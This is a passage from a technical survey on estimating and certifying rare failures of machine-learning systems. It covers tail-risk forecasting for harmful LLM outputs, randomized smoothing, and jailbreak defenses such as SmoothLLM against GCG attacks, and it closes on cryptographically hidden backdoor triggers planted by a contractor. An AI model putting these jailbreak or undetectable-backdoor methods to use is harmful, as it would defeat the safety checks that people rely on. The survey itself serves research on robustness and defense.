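The simplest way to estimate p is to test the system on independent draws from μ. If it passes N tests without a failure, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because a system with a higher failure rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. Showing that p is below 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. Limiting the probability of any failure to 1% over a million queries from an attacker with σ = 10⁻³ requires p to be at most 10⁻¹¹, which would take about 300 billion such tests to show.

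The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies measured failure rates by the expected number of queries to predict the number of incidents. Across 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of responses, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%. How the two models compare therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure.

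*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduces the problem of low probability estimation, which is to estimate how often a model produces a specified output on inputs from a formally defined distribution when random sampling is too slow. Wu and Hilton studied this problem because a change in the distribution can make a rare failure much more common. They compared two approaches on small transformer models.

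One approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects for having made them more common. If the search makes a failing input 1,000 times more likely, that input counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The other approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates to the rare output. Importance sampling worked better in the experiments, and both methods beat ordinary sampling.

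Parulekar and Liu (2026) report less favorable results for importance sampling in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They used the same eight input distributions and models with one, two and four layers, and tested outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They took their reference values from Wu and Hilton's 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random samples per distribution. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced the output, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton's evaluation had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

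Estimating p as zero is the worst error here, because it would make the bound p/σ zero for every smooth attacker. The strongest of Wu and Hilton's activation methods tends to overestimate p, especially for the rarest outputs, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid.

Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁶ can be split into six steps that each succeed one time in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the output and generates new ones near them. Its estimates were less biased overall, but a few were far too low, which they attribute to a poor fit in the tails of the assumed distribution of activations. If underestimates do much more harm than overestimates, the older activation method can still be the better choice.

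Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get thousands of harmless answers and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions without jailbreaks, which are tricks to get around safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next word. When it chose words partly at random and answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

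To estimate these probabilities, they altered the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from it and reweighted them. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to identify harmful answers.

They also had another model reword the questions without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose about two-million-fold, from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 for the worst of 25 rewordings. This is consistent with the best-of-n bound. The average over all 25 rewordings must be at least 0.28/25, or about 1.1%, so the risk from the worst one is at most 25 times the average. But the bound holds only if the tester measured p on a distribution that includes the rewordings. A tester who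 measured only the original question would have missed almost all of the risk.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test queries

A test set with no failures can still show how close the system comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response to the query shows a given behavior. The paper uses the highest values in a small test set to forecast the highest values in a much larger deployment.

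Their method assumes that the logarithm of these highest probabilities follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the forecast is 10^(−4.5) for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 10^(−3.4) for the riskiest in 100,000. In practice, they transform the ten highest probabilities so that the power law becomes a straight line, fit the line and extend it.

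They make three kinds of forecast, which correspond closely to quantities in the bounds above:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. This is the success rate of an attacker who draws n queries, knows which is best and submits it once.
- The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. This is p if exceeding the threshold counts as a failure.
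- The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behavior when each gets one response. This is the probability of any failure in a stream with δ = 0.

For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer or keyword. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

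The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test results. Forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

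The forecasting method did better on behavior frequency, with average errors of 0.76 to 0.84 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six to seven. For aggregate risk, the error was 1.3 orders of magnitude when forecasting from 1,000 queries. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

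The forecast curve also gives the conditional value at risk, which is the average forecast probability over the worst σ share of queries. For small σ, this average depends entirely on the extrapolated part of the curve. Jones and colleagues assumed that the test sets and deployments came from the same distribution and that attackers did not adapt. The deployments in their experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets. They expected the method to work for larger deployments but could not check.

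Angell and colleagues also used their own estimates to forecast the worst risk on new queries, and found a close match. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions into test and deployment sets, so most of the new queries were probably rewordings of questions already in the test set.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found less encouraging results on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 63. If p were too low by that factor, the bound p/σ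 would be too.

The forecast error has several parts. One is random noise, which has the same form for every model. Another arises if the true curve bends away from the fitted line. A third arises if the test set lacks a rare kind of input that appears in deployment, which makes the forecast too low. For example, in a game where users try to extract a password from a model, 0.32% of the prompts ended with text that an algorithm had optimized to break the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. No method can extrapolate to these prompts if the model's behavior on the others gives no information about them.

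Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that its highest risks in a large set of inputs lie close to the line fitted to a small set. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. Training against a risk score could teach a model to fail in ways that the score does not detect, such as revealing the password later in its answer. To check this, they sampled 8,064 longer responses per model in a harder version of the game. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the fine-tuned model leaked it in none.

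A change in the distribution between testing and deployment adds further error. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. When they tested the original model only on the mildest family of password attacks and deployed it against the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Fine-tuning reduced this error by a factor of about 59, but it required samples of the attacks used in deployment, which a defender facing a new kind of attack would not have.

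## Noise added by the defender

The bounds for a fixed system depend on limits on the attacker, such as σ, that an operator can't enforce. Smoothed analysis has a similar weakness, because an attacker may be able to avoid the natural noise it assumes. An operator can avoid this problem by adding noise to every input after it arrives. The attacker still chooses first, as in Spielman and Teng's model, but the noise is now part of the system, so the operator knows its distribution exactly and can measure how the system behaves under it.

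For inputs with many coordinates, σ relative to the uniform distribution is still far too small for the failure bound p/σ to be useful. Comparing noisy versions of the altered input with noisy versions of the original works much better, because their distributions overlap heavily if the alteration is small.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing applies this idea to classifiers. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate of each copy, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. Earlier researchers had proved weaker robustness guarantees for this method, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the best possible one for Gaussian noise.

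For an input x, let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and p_B the probability that it receives the runner-up. The vote then has the same winner for every input within a distance R of x, where

R = (s/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius, measured in Euclidean distance, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. If s = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −2.33, so R is about 1.16.

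The proof is easiest with two labels. Of all the classifiers that give noisy copies of x the label A with probability p_A, the worst one for the defender has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's alteration. Moving the input a distance r toward that boundary lowers the probability of A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. In the example, a move of length 1 lowers it from 99% to 63%. A move of length 1.16 lowers it to 50%, and any longer move changes the vote. With any other classifier that has the same p_A, the vote stays at A for at least that distance. Since the real classifier might be the worst one, p_A and p_B alone can't justify a larger radius.

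The same argument bounds the probability of rare failures. If noisy copies of the original cause a failure with probability q, noisy copies of an input at distance r cause it with probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/s), regardless of the number of coordinates. For q = 10⁻⁶ and r = 2s, this is about 0.3%. The attacker therefore satisfies generalized smoothness, with the noise around the original input as the base distribution, although no fixed σ describes the attacker.

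### What the radius covers

A certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, whether or not it is correct. For example, a spam filter that accepts every message has an infinite certified radius. Cohen and colleagues therefore counted a test image as a success only if the system labeled it correctly and certified it to the required distance. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their system with s = 0.25 labeled 67% of images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With s = 1, it labeled only 44% correctly, and 12% correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.

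These distances are small. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, each between 0 and 1. An alteration of length 1.16 spread evenly over these values changes each by less than one of the usual 255 brightness levels. The noise is far larger, with a typical length of 194 for s = 0.5. Rotating the photograph usually changes it by much more than the radius, in which case the certificate provides no guarantee.

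The operator also has to estimate p_A by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the operator can only conclude that p_A is at least about 0.99993, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8s. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls this much sampling impractical for large models and studies how much certification worsens with fewer samples.

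Predicting without a certificate takes far fewer copies, but the system abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can still push the vote close to 50–50 and make the system abstain, which is a problem wherever abstaining causes harm. The noise must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew every random number in advance would face a deterministic classifier and could search for an input that defeats it.

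### Random changes without a vote

Researchers also measure a classifier's performance under random changes to its input for its own sake. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Webb and colleagues with defining this measure, called probabilistic robustness, in 2018. It depends on how likely a random change within a small neighborhood of an input is to cause an error.

Two later proposals lie between this average and the worst case. *Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case* (Rice et al., 2021) raises the loss from each change to a power q, averages the results and takes the q-th root. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey et al., 2022) ignores a fixed share of changes, those with the highest losses, and takes the largest loss among the rest. Suppose 1% of changes cause a loss of 1 and the rest cause none. The first criterion gives 0.01 for q = 1 and 0.63 for q = 10,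 and approaches 1 as q grows. The second gives 0 if the ignored share is 2%, and 1 if it is 0.5%.

Both criteria again assume that the noise occurs naturally. If the deployed classifier adds none, an attacker who finds one of the 1% of changes that are harmful can submit it every time. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* cites a 2021 finding that training on random changes improves probabilistic robustness but leaves almost no worst-case robustness. A classifier that votes over randomly changed copies of the input can guarantee worst-case robustness when 99% of the changes are harmless. If the changes are Gaussian with s = 0.5, the vote protects against every alteration shorter than 1.16.

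Most robustness research still concerns the worst case, according to *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to probabilistic robustness. Later work has mainly dealt with how to measure probabilistic robustness and train for it. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) gives a conservative estimate when the distribution of changes to the input is unknown. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* notes that few methods train for probabilistic robustness directly and proposes one based on a lower bound for it.

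*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random changes to prompts that preserve their meaning. These changes systematically shift the average output of a model's components. Correcting the shift recovered much of the lost performance without retraining and allowed certificates for more examples. The results apply to users who phrase the same question differently, but not to an attacker who searches for the worst phrasing.

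### Why text is harder

Defenders cannot add numerical noise to words, so for text they mask, delete or replace words at random. They measure the distance between two texts by the number of edits.

Masking gives the simplest certificate. Suppose a text has N words, the system keeps k of them at random in each copy and hides the rest, and an attacker has replaced r words. A copy is unaffected if it contains none of the replaced words, which happens with probability

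C(N − r, k)/C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from N. In the worst case, every affected copy switches from the winning label to the runner-up. The vote is therefore safe if p_A − p_B is more than twice the probability that a copy is affected.

If the system keeps 20 of 200 words, six replacements leave 53% of copies unaffected and seven leave 47%. With two labels and p_A = 0.99, the certificate covers six replacements. If the system keeps half the words or more, the certificate can't cover even one replacement, because it may affect at least half the copies. The classifier therefore has to work from a small fragment of the text. The fragment may be enough to tell whether a film review is favorable, since many of the review's words express the same opinion, but it may omit a "not" that changes the meaning of an instruction.

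The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Replacing "bomb" with "boat" makes "How do I build a bomb?" harmless, so no accurate detector of harmful requests can have a certified radius of even one word around that question. Someone can also ask for the same instructions in a sentence that shares almost no words with the original. A radius that covered the rewording would also cover many sentences with different meanings. Images have less of this problem, because very small changes to pixel values rarely change what a picture shows.

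A chatbot's answer is also harder to certify because it is a long text instead of a single label. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) points out that changing one token, the unit of text a model generates, affects the probabilities of all later tokens. Guaranteeing that no token will change is very demanding, and even a harmless change of wording counts as a failure. The paper's certificates guarantee that specified harmful outputs won't appear, but they cover poisoned training data, not altered prompts. Most certificates against altered prompts apply to a classification, such as whether a request is harmful.

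### Certificates for language models

The firmest results are for classifiers that delete words. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the method for sequences with two possible labels, and *CERT-ED* (2024) extended it to text with more labels. Deletion gives certificates against inserted and removed words as well as replaced ones, because deleting words from texts of different lengths can leave the same fragment. In *AdaptDel* (2025), Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues delete a larger share of the words in longer texts, which usually have more words than the classifier needs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, to classify the fragments. The table gives their results with about 90% of words deleted from a text of average length, counting misclassified texts as having radius zero.

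| Task | Average words | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Mean certified radius, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings, five classes | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.99 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.86 |
| Spam detection | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.25 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.65 |

These certificates assume a limit on the number of edits but nothing about how the attacker finds them. For film reviews, raising the minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95% increased the mean radius from 0.34 to 4.26 words and lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 85.3%. At a 90% minimum rate, the median certificate covered about 6 × 10¹⁴ texts, all within a few edits of the original review. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

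*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to harmful-request detectors built by changing a language model's system prompt. For attacks that add text after the request, the average certified radius was 6.57 tokens with masking and 6.41 with random replacement, using a million samples per request. With random changes to characters, it was 5.26 characters. According to the paper, its certificates on this set of requests are fairly close to a limit estimated from human annotations, so better mathematics may not extend them much. A certificate that a detector will keep flagging harmful requests doesn't limit its false alarms, since a detector that flags everything would have an infinite radius.

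Some methods certify more edits by making stronger assumptions. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces words with synonyms and multiplies the worst-case effect of the attacker's edits by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which represents how well the replacements restore the original meaning. If γ = 0.4 and p_A − p_B = 0.9, its condition holds even when the attacker has replaced every word, so the certificate is only as reliable as the value of γ. *CluCERT* also counts edits after a language model has shortened the text to its most important words, so one edit to the full text could count as several if it changes which words the model keeps.

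A large reported radius can also come from a mistake. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average radius of 14.6 tokens while keeping 70% of the tokens in each copy. The condition in its theorem is weaker than the one its proof derives, which is the masking condition above. At 70%, one replaced token affects 70% of copies, so p_A − p_B would have to exceed 1.4, but a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. The proof therefore doesn't certify even one token. The paper also reports that the defense reduced the success rate of GCG, a well-known attack method, from 84.2% to 1.2%, which is evidence about the attacks tested but not a guarantee.

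SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, protects a model's full answers. It randomly changes some characters in each of several copies of a prompt, gets an answer to each copy, and returns one that agrees with the majority on whether to comply with a harmful request. Its certificate, as stated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that the attacker's added text is k-unstable, meaning that it stops working once k or more of its characters change.

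Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models. The success rate of attacks fell roughly exponentially with the number of changed characters but did not reach zero. For GCG attacks on Llama 2, their fitted curve levels off at 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε, which they estimate from known attacks. In their example, k is 6 and ε is 5%. If a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them from the attacker, and 10% of the characters in each of ten copies are changed at random, their formula gives a probability below one in 10,000 that the attack wins a vote among the copies.

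However, the formula requires ε to hold for each attack, while the measured success rate is an average over many. If one attack in twenty survived every change and the rest never did, the average would still be 5%, but voting would never stop the one that survives. Attackers have good reason to look for such an attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who see the random choices or adapt to them during the vote. They note that random character changes make it hard for gradient-based methods like GCG to adapt, but that an attacker could in theory search on a substitute model instead. The certificate therefore depends partly on how difficult that search is.

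## Attackers limited to feasible computation

A smoothing certificate covers every alteration within its radius, including those no attacker could ever find. Cryptographers accept a weaker guarantee that covers only feasible attacks. An attacker could break a 128-bit encryption key by trying all 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, but at a trillion tries per second this would take about 10¹⁹ years. An attacker with unlimited time can break any method that uses a short key to encrypt much longer messages. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether machine learning could likewise tolerate inputs that fool a classifier, as long as nobody could feasibly find them.

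Limiting the attacker's computation can't protect a system if failures are common and the attacker may submit anything. If an ordinary draw causes a failure with probability p, a best-of-n attacker with a private copy of the system needs only about 1/p draws to find one. The failures must therefore be extraordinarily rare, or the attacker must start from a given input and change only a little of it. Garg and colleagues study attackers restricted to such small changes.

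Theorists usually call a computation feasible if its running time is polynomial in the problem size n. They call a probability negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n.

### Computational robustness as a game

The definition follows the style of cryptography, with a game between a challenger and an attacker:

1. The challenger draws training examples from a fixed distribution and trains a classifier on them.
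2. The challenger draws one more example and gives the attacker the input x and its correct label.
3. The attacker can query the classifier and draw further examples for as long as its running time allows. It then returns an input x′.

The attacker wins if x′ differs from x in at most b coordinates and the classifier mislabels x′. The classifier may also reject an input, which defeats the attacker if the input was altered but counts as an error if it was not. Similarly, a learner facing clean-label injection can abstain without penalty only on inserted inputs.

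A classifier has computational risk at most R if every polynomial-time attacker wins with probability at most R plus a negligible amount. Without the limit on running time, the same game gives the usual worst-case risk. Because the challenger's own steps are efficient, anyone who claims to have an attack can prove it by playing the game repeatedly and winning more often than the bound allows. Claims that no feasible attack exists depend on unproven assumptions, most commonly that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

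### Signing the inputs

Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of ordinary inputs, but for 60% of inputs, some change of at most ten bits fools it. Garg and colleagues keep this classifier unchanged and attach a digital signature to each input. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public verification key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature fails the check and otherwise gives the old classifier's answer.

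If all inputs shared one pair of keys, the learner would need the verification key in addition to its examples. That would make the problem trivial, because whoever supplied the key could supply a robust classifier instead. Garg and colleagues therefore generate a new pair of keys for each input and attach the verification key to it. But the attacker can then replace the attached key with one from its own pair and sign whatever it likes.

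An error-correcting code prevents this by adding enough redundancy to a string that a reader can recover it even if a fixed share of the bits are wrong. To make the classifier read a different key, the attacker has to change more bits than the code can correct.

For example, suppose the signature takes up 500 bits, the encoded key takes up 10,000 bits, and the code can correct any 1,000 errors. An attacker with unlimited time changes ten bits of the original input, tries every possible signature until one passes the check, and writes it over the old one. This takes at most 510 changes and works on 60% of inputs. An attacker limited to feasible computation can't forge the signature, and 1,000 changes aren't enough to replace the key, so it succeeds only on the 2% of inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway.

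Some systems, such as self-driving cars reading traffic signs, can't reject inputs that look suspicious. For this case, Garg and colleagues construct a different problem in which the signature determines the label. Inputs with label 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, while inputs with label 0 carry copies of an invalid one, and the classifier answers 1 if it finds any valid copy. A feasible attacker can't create a valid copy or make enough changes to spoil them all, so it almost never succeeds. An unlimited attacker can make the classifier answer 1 on any input with label 0 by forging a single valid copy, so the classifier is wrong on half of all inputs.

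Both constructions depend on the limit b because the signatures protect an honest input only from small alterations. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so an attacker who writes a whole input can also sign it, and the classifier will accept it. The signatures would therefore not stop a prompt that the attacker composes. In 2019, Garg and colleagues left open whether computational robustness can exceed worst-case robustness for natural problems, such as image classification.

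### A gap requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose that unlimited attackers beat some classifier 60% of the time and feasible ones only 2%, and that drawing examples, training and measuring distances are all efficient. Each time the game reaches the attacker's turn, we can write the claim "some input within b changes of x fools this classifier" as a formula in true-or-false variables. Any assignment that makes the formula true encodes such an input. About 60% of these formulas have a solution, but no feasible algorithm finds one more than about 2% of the time.

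The proof then combines many formulas into one that is satisfied only by solving at least 31% of them, a threshold halfway between the two success rates. Further combining gives an efficient way to generate formulas that almost always have a solution, though feasible algorithms almost never find one.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some of them are hard to solve in the worst case. Feasible attackers do essentially as well in this game as unlimited ones unless some problems in NP are hard on average, which is a stronger condition than P ≠ NP. It was still open in 2019 whether a gap between the two kinds of attacker also implies that one-way functions exist. The procedure generates hard formulas without their solutions, whereas a one-way function would provide hard problems together with their solutions.

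### Attacks that are easy to find

For one large family of distributions, limiting the attacker to feasible computation helps very little. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, studied product distributions, in which the n coordinates of an input are independent of one another. They measure distance by the number of changed coordinates, as in the signature construction. If a classifier has failure rate p, a polynomial-time attacker can raise it to any chosen ρ below 1 by changing on average at most

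(2/p)·√(n·ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

coordinates. With a million coordinates and p = 10%, the attacker can make the classifier fail 99% of the time by changing about 46,000 coordinates, or less than 5% of them.

The attacker goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it estimates the probability that the classifier will fail if the remaining coordinates are filled in at random. If some value would raise this probability by at least about 1/√n, the attacker uses that value. Otherwise it changes the coordinate only if the actual value would lower the probability. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the attacker can make only about √n such increases. Random sampling gives good enough estimates, so the attacker needs only the classifier's outputs, the correct labels and a supply of ordinary inputs.

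This doesn't contradict the signature construction, because a signature depends on the message it signs, so the coordinates of a signed input aren't independent. Real images and texts aren't product distributions either, since neighboring pixels and words are strongly related. The two results don't establish how much limiting the attacker's computation helps for ordinary data. The attack also requires the classifier to have a fairly high failure rate p. For a million coordinates, the bound exceeds the number of coordinates once p falls below about 0.5%, so the theorem gives no useful attack on a more reliable classifier.

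Training data fit the assumption better, because i.i.d. examples are independent by definition. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody apply the same method with each training example as one coordinate. If a learner trained on a million examples has a 10% chance of mislabeling a particular input, an attacker can raise that chance to 99% by replacing about 46,000 examples with others that are also correctly labeled. But each sample used to estimate a probability now requires training the model once. Estimating a probability to within 0.001 takes around 100,000 samples, so a million examples would require on the order of 10¹¹ training runs. The attack runs in polynomial time but is infeasible for a large model.

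### Hardness that hurts the learner

Computational limits can also hinder the defender. Even when a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, finding it may be computationally infeasible. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs such a task.

The learner has to tell random bit strings from the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that looks random. The generator uses the product of two secret primes, and anyone who knows the primes can tell the two kinds of string apart efficiently. The generator's outputs are so sparse among all possible strings that a robust classifier can tolerate changes comparable in size to the strings. A learner who doesn't know the primes can't feasibly do much better than guessing, under a standard assumption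 about arithmetic with such products.

In this form, even ordinary classification is infeasible. To separate it from robust classification, Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate that reveals the label. A learner can then classify ordinary inputs correctly just by reading that coordinate, but an attacker can overwrite it with a small change, so robust learning remains as hard as before.

According to Garg and colleagues, work by Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan and by Bubeck's group shows that such problems exist if one-way functions do. On some of them, an attacker who changes a vanishing share of the coordinates can almost always defeat any classifier that a polynomial-time learner produces. Adding signatures to the inputs of such a problem combines the two kinds of hardness. A classifier that resists feasible attackers then exists, but no polynomial-time learner can find one that resists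 unlimited attackers.

Computational hardness helps whichever side has the secret. It helps the learner in the signature construction, where the attacker lacks the signing key, and the attacker in the task with two primes, where the learner lacks the primes. Both sides are limited to polynomial time in each case, so the results don't depend on one side having more computing power.

### Reusing a test set

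The earlier methods for measuring a failure rate assumed that each test was a fresh draw. In practice, people reuse test data and choose what to try next based on earlier results. Data science competitions are an extreme case, with hundreds of teams repeatedly checking their work against the same data.

The theoretical version is another game, in which a mechanism holds n independent draws from a distribution and an analyst asks for the averages of quantities over the whole distribution. The mechanism has to answer each query to within, say, 0.1. If the analyst writes down all the queries in advance, the mechanism can answer with the sample averages. With 10,000 records and yes-or-no queries, these are all accurate with 99% probability for up to about 10⁸⁴ queries. If each query can depend on earlier answers, the best efficient mechanisms can answer only about n² queries, or 100 million,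 ignoring logarithmic factors. They add random noise to their answers to hide the details of the sample.

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that if one-way functions exist, no efficient mechanism can answer many more than n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to order n², which nearly matches the number that efficient mechanisms can answer.

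In these attacks, the distribution is uniform over 2,000n numbered records, each containing its own encryption key. The analyst encrypts a query's value on each record with that record's key. The mechanism has the keys only for the records in its sample, so it can't feasibly read the query's values on other records. It therefore has to rely on the sample to be accurate, and its answers gradually reveal which records the sample contains. The analyst identifies these records with a fingerprinting code, a technique for tracing pirated films and software to the customers who leaked them. The analyst can then ask about a quantity that is 0 on every record in the sample but has other values elsewhere, and the mechanism has no way to answer correctly.

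The limit on computation here applies to the mechanism, which is the defender. A mechanism with unlimited time could break the encryption, and if the records are short enough, it can answer exponentially many adaptive queries. But Steinke and Ullman also proved that unlimited computation doesn't help once each record has about n² bits.

The analyst has a large advantage in these attacks because it chose the distribution and knows all the keys. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023) object in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* that someone who knows the distribution would have little reason to ask about it. In their balanced model, a sampler chooses the distribution and provides the data, while a separate analyst asks the queries and receives no information from the sampler. The sampler's and analyst's algorithms can both be public.

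Every efficient mechanism still fails after about n² queries if a standard form of public-key encryption is secure. Each record now contains its own secret key and a master public key shared by all records. The analyst first asks for the bits of the master public key one at a time. Since all records agree on these bits, an accurate mechanism must reveal them. With this key, the analyst can encrypt a value for any record without knowing that record's secret key, and the rest of the attack proceeds as before.

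Nissim and colleagues prove that attacks of this type need public-key cryptography, because two strangers could use any such attack to agree on a secret over a public channel. One would play the sampler and the mechanism, and the other would play the analyst. Both would know the true answer to the final query, but an eavesdropper couldn't work it out, because otherwise a mechanism could use the same method to answer correctly. No such protocol is secure against an eavesdropper with unlimited time, so an attack with this structure can't defeat every mechanism with unlimited computation in the balanced model. As of 2023, no one knew whether some mechanism with unlimited computation could answer exponentially many queries however long the records are.

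In the worst case, an efficient defender therefore gains little when the attacker does not know the distribution. But records that contain encryption keys are unusual data. Nissim and colleagues regard results like theirs as a reason to look for mechanisms that work on more natural families of distributions.

### A trigger that no tester can produce

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger. Suppose a contractor builds a spam filter that automatically accepts any message in which 256 particular bits form a valid signature of the rest. If only one signature is valid, a tester who fills in those bits at random has about a 10⁻⁷⁷ chance of success per try. A cleverer search won't help, because finding a trigger would mean forging a signature. The contractor can get any message through by signing it with the secret key.

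Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that signatures can hide a backdoor in this way. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their results. A tester who can only query the model can't feasibly find any input on which the altered model and the original differ. In another version, even a tester who can read the entire model can't feasibly tell whether it has a backdoor.

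Tests of the spam filter would correctly show that the backdoor has almost no effect on its failure rate under μ. But the contractor's messages are so improbable under μ that the bound p/σ guarantees nothing. The system is protected from other attackers because failures are hard to find, but the contractor planted the backdoor and already knows how to trigger it.

An operator might still remove a backdoor without finding it. The 2022 paper shows how to do this for models that meet a certain smoothness condition, using a method similar to randomized smoothing. The operator also gains an advantage when the contractor exploits the backdoor, because the contractor has to send it a triggered message, an example the operator could never have produced itself.

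### Detecting a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues study whether a defender can recognize a trigger when it arrives. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution μ and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance draws the trigger from μ.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of draws from μ.
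4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which. It can inspect the function and draw more inputs from μ.

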